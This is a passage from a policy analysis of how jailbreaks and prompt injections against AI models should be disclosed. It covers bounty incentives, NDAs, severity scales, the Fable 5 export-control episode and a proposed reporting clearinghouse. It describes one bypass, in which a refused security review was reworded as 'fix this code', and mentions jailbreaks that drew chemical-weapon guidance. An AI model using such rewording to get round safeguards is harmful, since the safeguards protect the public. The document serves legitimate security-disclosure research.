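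For AI models, the timing depends mainly on who controls each copy. Suppose a company runs a model on its own servers and also lets anyone download the parameters. A tester finds a jailbreak and a prompt injection that both work on every copy.

| | Copy on the company's servers | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| **Jailbreak** | The company fixes it for everyone at once | The attacker keeps his old copy |
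| **Prompt injection** | The company fixes it for everyone at once | Operators want the fix but may be slow to install it |

The company runs the model on its own servers, so it can retrain a safeguard classifier and apply it to every user, including those who would refuse the update if they could. It can also search its logs for earlier uses of the jailbreak. No vendor of ordinary desktop software has this much control. The company can therefore deploy a fix before the attack is published, and a tester loses little by waiting for it.

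Nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, point out that a developer who releases an improved version can't make anyone use it, and that people who want to misuse the model have a reason to avoid the new version. The last premise fails for the jailbreak because the people who most need to receive the fix will refuse it.

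Publishing also does less harm here than it first appears. As Seger and colleagues explain, someone with the parameters can get around the developer's safeguards or retrain the model to do what the developer had prevented, and nobody has found a reliable way to stop this. An attacker who can do this doesn't need a jailbreak, so the prompt mostly helps people who lack the skill or hardware for retraining, or who use the model through a website someone else runs. The prompt is more dangerous if it also works on hosted models, as some jailbreaks do.

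Prompt injection on downloaded copies is more like an ordinary software vulnerability. The firm that runs the copy could lose its own or its customers' data, so it wants the fix and will install it eventually. Public notice may be the only way to reach such firms, because the developer doesn't know who they are. Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many third-party users, no way to inform only the friendly ones and no central authority to install a defence. All three conditions hold for downloaded models, but none holds when a company hosts its own model, at least for attacks that work on no other model.

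### The case for openness

Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, defends security testers who share their techniques. OPSEC, or operational security, is the practice of keeping useful information from an opponent. He accepts that nobody can fully patch prompt injection, but argues that defenders who understand how attacks work can still choose better controls. He would count a 50 to 90 percent reduction in risk as significant. He compares objections to published prompts with earlier objections to Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made software exploits.

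His other main argument is that serious attackers learn little from published prompts. They have known for years how to build programs that combine and vary attack strings, and better AI models are making such programs easier to write. He adds that when a prompt works on a client, the testers he knows keep it private and share only the technique or category.

Miessler also cites an analysis in which his own AI system had dozens of agents argue both sides. By his account, the results were mixed but favoured defenders. The analysis deserves little weight because a debate between agents doesn't produce new data on what attackers and defenders did.

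In Elastic's *Why we release our security research*, researchers at Endgame, a security company that later became part of Elastic, defend two of their own releases. One was EMBER, a dataset and a machine learning model for recognising malicious software. The other was a program that used reinforcement learning to alter malicious files until such a model no longer recognised them. The researchers admit that EMBER gives attackers something like the source code of a modern malware detector, but they released it because they thought it was more important for researchers and defenders to see where these detectors are weak.

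The researchers considered the evasion program easier to justify because it targeted a model that resembled commercial products but wasn't a copy of one, and because real attackers would have needed much effort to use it and had easier ways to avoid detection. The researchers also published the best defence they knew. They recommend that anyone planning a release first debate it with people who have no stake in it, warn those affected early and leave generous time before publication.

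They don't favour releasing everything. They wrote the piece in the week after OpenAI announced GPT-2, and they thought unskilled attackers should probably not have the full model. Fake text and images exploit human perception, which nobody can patch. In their view, someone who thinks a model may be dangerous should be able to submit it for review, and the public report should include a way to reduce the harm.

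### The case for restraint

Miessler was answering Disesdi Susanna Cox, who wrote that publishing successful prompts makes nobody safer. As he quotes her, the attacks have no security fix, and training a system to resist even 50,000 prompts leaves nearly infinite variations. An attacker can take a single prompt from a public library and vary it until something works. Cox argues that testers who publish the prompts they use endanger every client they have ever had.

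She denies that an effective fix exists, and her argument doesn't depend on attackers being ignorant. Even an attacker who could write his own prompts saves time if someone gives him a good one to start from. Nasr and colleagues succeeded with adapted versions of known attacks, which supports her on this point. But by the same reasoning, any weakness that nobody can fully repair would have to stay secret, even though potential victims may be able to limit the damage if they know about it.

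Seger and colleagues favour restraint in releasing whole models. They accept that openness has brought large net benefits for most software and for AI so far, but argue that some future models will be too dangerous to release, at least at first. Attackers could remove the safeguards and would learn about weaknesses they couldn't easily have found otherwise. Defenders would need time and money to study the same weaknesses, fixes would often be difficult, and flaws would persist in the many products built on the model.

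They propose to keep many of the benefits of openness by other means. A developer can release a model in stages, or give researchers and auditors enough access to study it without letting them keep a copy. She can also show attacks to selected testers before deciding what to publish. The drawback is that she then chooses who may look for her mistakes.

*Protecting Sensitive Information*, an essay on material useful to terrorists, adds that restraint doesn't require censorship. Terrorists can already read many public risk assessments and papers that imagine creative attacks. The essay attributes some of the resistance to changing this to a mistaken belief that any remedy must restrict speech by law, and it recommends more discipline among the people who publish. Voluntary discipline is weakest, though, when many people hold the same information, because any one of them can publish it.

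### Where the two sides actually disagree

Miessler and Cox both want testers not to disclose the exact prompts that worked on a client, and Elastic's researchers would warn affected parties first. The remaining disagreement is mostly about public libraries of prompts and detailed methods. The value of publishing these depends heavily on whether attackers could produce something as good on their own, and recent evidence suggests that this varies by model.

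FAR.AI's automated toolkit broke Grok 4.5 with so few resources that serious attackers hardly need published prompts for it, as Miessler would expect. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so publishing a working prompt for either model would give most attackers something they couldn't easily make themselves.

When attacks can be automated with little effort, defenders also gain less from a published library. A developer can run the same toolkit on her own model and produce attacks suited to its current version, which a library of older prompts can't provide.

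## Who should be told about an attack, and when

Someone who finds a jailbreak has more choices than publishing it or keeping quiet:

- silence, which leaves the developer to discover the attack herself
- a private report to the developer alone
- sharing among developers, so that every company with a vulnerable model hears about the attack but the public doesn't
- coordinated disclosure, which means telling the developer first and the public later, after a fix or an agreed delay
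- immediate publication, which reaches developers and attackers at the same moment

The earlier example with invented numbers shows how much the choice can matter. Five groups are already misusing a jailbreak, publishing the prompt would lead 195 more to misuse it, and the developer needs four weeks to release a fix. The table gives the group-weeks of misuse over a year, for a fix that divides the attack's success rate by 240 and for one that divides it by 15.

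| Choice | 240-fold cut | 15-fold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 260 | 260 |
| Private report | 21 | 36 |
| Coordinated disclosure of the full prompt | 60 | 660 |
| Immediate publication | 840 | 1,440 |

Sharing among developers matters when a second company's model is equally useful and has the same weakness. If only the first developer hears about the jailbreak, the five groups can switch models and carry on. Coordinated disclosure that overlooks the second company is far worse, because all 200 groups then move to a model that nobody has fixed, and misuse reaches 9,620 group-weeks.

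A private report does best in the table because the developer always acts on it. If she instead fixes the problem only with probability q, expected misuse after a private report is 260 − 239q with the better fix. Coordinated disclosure is then better whenever q is below about 84 percent, provided the threat of publication would make her act for certain. With the weaker fix, publishing the full prompt is worse than silence, because so many people try variants that still work.

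Someone who finds an attack could also wait for the fix and then publish only a general description of it. That would put some pressure on the developer and give attackers much less to copy.

### What the finder gains

A private report may earn a bounty or lead to paid testing work. Publication brings immediate attention, as when the security press covered a researcher's disputed claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. Selling the attack may pay more than either, and keeping it secret preserves its value for later.

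The terms of a bounty can determine whether a researcher reports an attack to the developer or publishes it at once. Suppose a researcher values public credit at $5,000 now, or $4,000 after a three-month wait. A bounty pays $25,000, but the researcher sees only a 15 percent chance that the developer will accept the jailbreak as universal, so the expected payment is $3,750. If the bounty requires a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) that forbids publication forever, the researcher does better to publish at once. If the NDA expires after three months, reporting is worth $7,750, because the researcher also gets the delayed credit. The developer can therefore attract this researcher without raising the bounty.

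Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, discuss these incentives in an August 2026 essay for AI Frontiers. They point out that reporting also carries legal risk, because testing a model for harmful answers violates most developers' usage policies, and the legal protection companies offer security researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

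Someone who finds a flaw and feels badly treated may publish it out of anger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn companies not to threaten researchers or break promises to them, citing an independent researcher who publicly disclosed six flaws in Microsoft products. They also note that Hacker News commenters mostly criticised the NDA for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty. These are anecdotes, and nobody seems to have counted how many people avoid bounties because of an NDA.

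### What the developer gains

A developer who fixes a jailbreak reduces misuse, but the fix takes staff time and usually blocks some legitimate requests. She loses little by ignoring the jailbreak if most of the harm falls on other people. Concealing it protects her reputation, since developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing.

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak. He used the company's address for such reports and attached screenshots, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Gleave has better contacts because FAR.AI tests models for several developers, but he reports that these developers still dispute the severity of findings and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

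Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that developers leave some reports unanswered because they fear lawsuits, since a written record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence. They mention that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill limiting developers' liability for mass harm, and later retreated from that position. This suggests that developers worry about liability, but it doesn't show that any of them ignored a report for that reason. Overworked or disorganised staff would also leave reports unanswered.

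A publication deadline can lead a developer to fix a flaw she would otherwise ignore. Suppose a fix costs her $200,000 and ignoring the report costs her $50,000 in expected losses from misuse, so she ignores it. If the finder will publish in 90 days, and publication before a fix would cost her $500,000, she fixes it. By committing to a date first, the finder becomes the leader in a Stackelberg game. If the threat works, the flaw is fixed before the attack becomes public.

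A threat to publish a jailbreak pressures the developer to fix it only if she believes the threat. If the jailbreak gives useful help with a biological weapon, she may guess that a responsible finder would never publish the prompt, so the threat is least believable for the attacks that most need a fix. A threat to announce only that an unfixed jailbreak exists is more believable, because the finder could carry it out in good conscience. An indefinite NDA would prevent the finder from making even that announcement.

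### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, a private report led to the withdrawal of a model with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic released the model, Fable 5, on June 9. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested it and found a way around some of its safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Herrera and Nolan attribute this account to two people familiar with Amazon. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes a more deliberate warning, in which Amazon called officials that evening to share its report. At least five other companies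 called the administration that evening or the next morning.

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic now needed government approval to give either model to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and those it employed. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

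Anthropic and the government disagree about what happened in the hours before the order. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models and offered no details of the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

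Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks were deadlocked by June 16. On June 26, the government let a small group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained the new classifier, which by the company's own figures blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but raises more false alarms. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic reports could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. If so, the classifier denied attackers very little, and the extra false alarms affected honest programmers.

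### What Amazon's report contained

Amazon did not publish its report, but Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, who founded the security firm Luta Security and helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure. She says in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she is apparently the only outside expert to have read it. She also says, in a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2026) quotes, that Anthropic isn't paying her.

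Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

Moussouris denies that this was a bypass, because defenders need a model that can find a flaw, fix it and test the fix. She also predicted that removing the behaviour would make the model worse for defence, and she was right, at least according to Anthropic. But the technique was arguably a bypass in a narrow sense, since rewording a request got an answer that the safeguards had blocked.

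Anthropic initially said it had seen the technique find a few minor flaws that were already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* later added that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reports that all eight other models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

Outside support for the main claims varies:

| Claim | Who supports it |
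|---|---|
| The controls began on June 12 and ended on June 30 | Anthropic and the Commerce Department |
| The technique involved asking the model to fix code | Anthropic and Moussouris |
| Weaker models could do the same work | Anthropic's tests, and Moussouris's general view of capable models |
| The new classifier blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time | Anthropic |
| Government testers found the safeguards extraordinarily strong | Anthropic, describing CAISI's opinion |
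| Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | Sacks, and in part unnamed officials |
| A Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak | Unnamed sources, with no published evidence |

Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, attributes the last claim to Semafor. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

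An Amazon spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. The statement is consistent with a Politico source's claim that the government had asked for feedback on Fable 5, but doesn't confirm it.

In its statements, the government said more about who might use the models than about the jailbreak. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use them, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. When he lifted the controls, he referred to his department's evaluation of that risk in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to steps meant to limit misuse of Fable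 5's cyber abilities. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The two sides disagreed mainly about what the bypass implied. Anthropic argued that it exposed only abilities that other models already had. An administration official told Axios that those other models were not comparable threats because they fell short of Mythos. A small hole in the safeguards around a very capable model is worrying if someone can widen it. Anthropic replies that its safety margin exists so that small holes lead only to low-risk tasks. Testing could show whether Amazon's technique could have reached anything more dangerous, but nobody has published such a test.

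The episode also changes the incentives for future reports. If telling a government about a narrow jailbreak can shut down a product within two days, developers have a reason to share less with officials, while their rivals have a reason to share more. Nolan quotes a policy researcher, Ben Murphy, warning that companies might become less open with the government. A source close to the government's thinking, however, said Anthropic would have avoided the controls by promptly fixing the problem or pausing access. Developers who accept this view will take reports more seriously.

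### Letting known defenders through

Moussouris continued to criticise the safeguards in a later post, complaining that oversensitive guardrails were turning defenders away and wasting computing power. One remedy is to vary the blocks according to who is asking. In October 2026, Anthropic expanded a programme that checks the identity and work of security professionals and blocks fewer of their requests.

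Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers of access to Claude for verified defenders. The first covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software, the second adds authorised simulated attacks, and the third is for organisations that test systems such as power grids. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage hacking challenges, five times each. Without verification, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With first-tier access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. With second-tier access, they blocked none and 34 succeeded.

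These results show that the tiers separate defensive work from simulated attacks, but not how many ordinary repair jobs the safeguards still interrupt, which was Moussouris's complaint.

### A scale for severity

In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

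- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks it works on
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with language models he needs to turn the technique into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily he can obtain the technique

The sum of the scores gives one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level if the scores seem to understate the danger, for example because no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

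Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had let a model discover it that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. A jailbreak that gets a model to do essentially the same thing today gains an attacker nothing, because every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak's level is CJS-0.

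Disclosure can therefore move the scores in opposite directions:

| Situation | Capability gain | Discoverability |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted finder reports a new technique and keeps it confidential | High | Zero |
| Someone posts the technique online | High | Full score |
| Widely available tools can now do the same work | Zero | Full score |

Publishing the jailbreak raises the discoverability score but doesn't lower the capability gain, which falls only when people can get the same results without the jailbroken model. Publishing the model's *output*, such as the details of a software flaw, can make that possible.

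The discoverability rule may give a confidential jailbreak a score of zero while criminals are already using it, because a finder's silence doesn't stop others from finding the same technique. The rule may also encourage finders to publish too soon, because a finder whose report is stuck in a queue can raise the jailbreak's severity score by posting it publicly.

Capability gain matters most, and it depends on which tools the assessor compares against. If Anthropic's tests of other models are right, Amazon's technique would probably score zero. Anthropic had argued much the same to the government a few weeks before it published the scale. The argument may be sound, but a developer grading jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in finding that other tools can do as much. The ban on lowering a score offers little protection if the first score is zero.

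*Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the bug bounty programme 0DIN, scores a jailbreak out of 10. The score combines the share of companies affected (weighted 25 percent), the share of models affected (15 percent), the share of harmful subjects the technique covers (30 percent) and the quality of the answers (30 percent). In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five companies, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, and its answers are rated 80 percent for quality. It scores 1.5 points for companies, 1.05 for models, 2 for subjects and 2.4 for quality, or 6.95 in total.

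This scale is little help in judging whether the answers add to what attackers already have, but it is useful for deciding how many developers to tell. A finder could reasonably use both.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, released a similar scale for cyber jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale scores capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery from zero to three. The capability gain score sets both a minimum and a maximum for the overall rating. The Forum says a jailbreak rated zero can still be harmful but falls under a company's ordinary policies. It invited comments until December 21 and advised against relying on the scale before then.

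An industry body is better suited than one company to maintain a scale. But the Forum's members are still developers, and the scale doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

### Where a finder can report

The available channels differ in whom they admit and what they let a finder say afterwards. This table draws mainly on Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

| Channel | Who can use it | Whom the finder may tell |
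|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse | People the company accepts, under an NDA | Nobody else without the company's consent |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme for Fable 5 | Anyone, without an NDA or payment | Other affected developers, and the public once the finder has coordinated the timing |
| Disclosure programmes at Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, where they exist | Finders of ordinary security flaws, because the programmes exclude jailbreaks | No agreed terms for jailbreaks |
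| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Other members |

Anthropic thus has an open channel for cyber jailbreaks and a closed one for biological ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this to outside pressure after the Fable 5 suspension, and the timing fits, because Anthropic announced the open programme on the day the controls ended. The type of harm may also explain part of the difference, because defenders can patch software flaws that a jailbroken model finds but have no comparable way to protect people from a toxin.

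Google says it excludes jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It directs people to the reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found a thumbs-down button that gave no acknowledgement and a legal form with no promise of action. They could not describe a jailbreak method through either.

They also dispute Google's reason, because a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Peng and colleagues' experiments on rapid response support this point, although nobody in them tried to get past the new defence. Google may be right that a lasting fix takes years, but it could still use a report to add a temporary block, or to learn that someone has found a way to get instructions for a chemical weapon.

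Developers can also help each other by sharing defences against attacks that are already public. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which combined publicly documented techniques. Other leading developers already defend against these techniques. The developers of the two weaker models could have read about them, so a rival's defences or training data would probably have helped more than another list of attacks.

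The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members actually share. Without that, outsiders can't tell whether the agreement has led to any fixes.

### How much confidentiality is justified

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that the case for NDAs is strongest before a fix exists, when attackers could use a published prompt immediately. Some secrecy can be justified after the fix too, because variants of the jailbreak often still work and the same jailbreak may work on other models. A finder's report may also contain dangerous instructions that the model produced, which remain dangerous after the fix.

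These reasons support hiding prompts and answers, but not the fact that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was or how long the developer took to fix it. Anthropic's bounty forbids participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without consent, and OpenAI's NDA covers findings as well as prompts. The agreements also don't clearly allow a finder to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. That restriction is the hardest to defend, since the other company could use the warning to protect people.

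Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower NDAs. The finder would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but could describe the work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay. Governments and other affected developers could hear about the jailbreak sooner. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want developers to publish their grading rules, let finders appeal to an independent expert and accept reports all year. Both find jailbreaks as part of their work and would benefit from these changes, but customers and regulators would also learn more under narrower NDAs, while attackers would get little to copy.

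### One report for every developer

A universal jailbreak may affect many companies, and the finder currently has to approach each one separately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually like an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them and tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once. After a limited embargo, the clearinghouse would help finders publish, pay them from a fund that developers support, and release statistics on how quickly each developer fixes jailbreaks.

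Their model is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. It brings affected companies together, arranges embargoes and publishes advisories once fixes are available. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. The project is at an early stage, and developers don't have to cooperate with it. The White House launched its own vulnerability clearinghouse the same month, but Moussouris says it covers open-source software and critical infrastructure.

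A clearinghouse would make it harder to decide when to publish an attack. If five developers each have a 90 percent chance of fixing a jailbreak within 90 days, and their chances are independent, there is only a 59 percent chance that all five will finish in time. If the clearinghouse waits for the slowest, one company can block publication indefinitely. If it publishes the jailbreak prompt on schedule, it exposes the users of any model that is still vulnerable. It could avoid much of this problem by releasing a general description at the deadline, naming the developers who hadn't finished, and holding back the prompt until they had.

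The clearinghouse would also hold working attacks on many models in one place, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. It could limit what they could steal by deleting prompts that developers no longer need for testing.

If governments are told at the same time as developers, officials may act before anyone has established how serious a jailbreak is, as the Fable 5 case showed. An independent severity grade in the first notice would give officials evidence beyond the developer's assurances and a rival's warnings. To provide this grade, the clearinghouse would need people who could test the affected model and its supposedly weaker competitors within hours.
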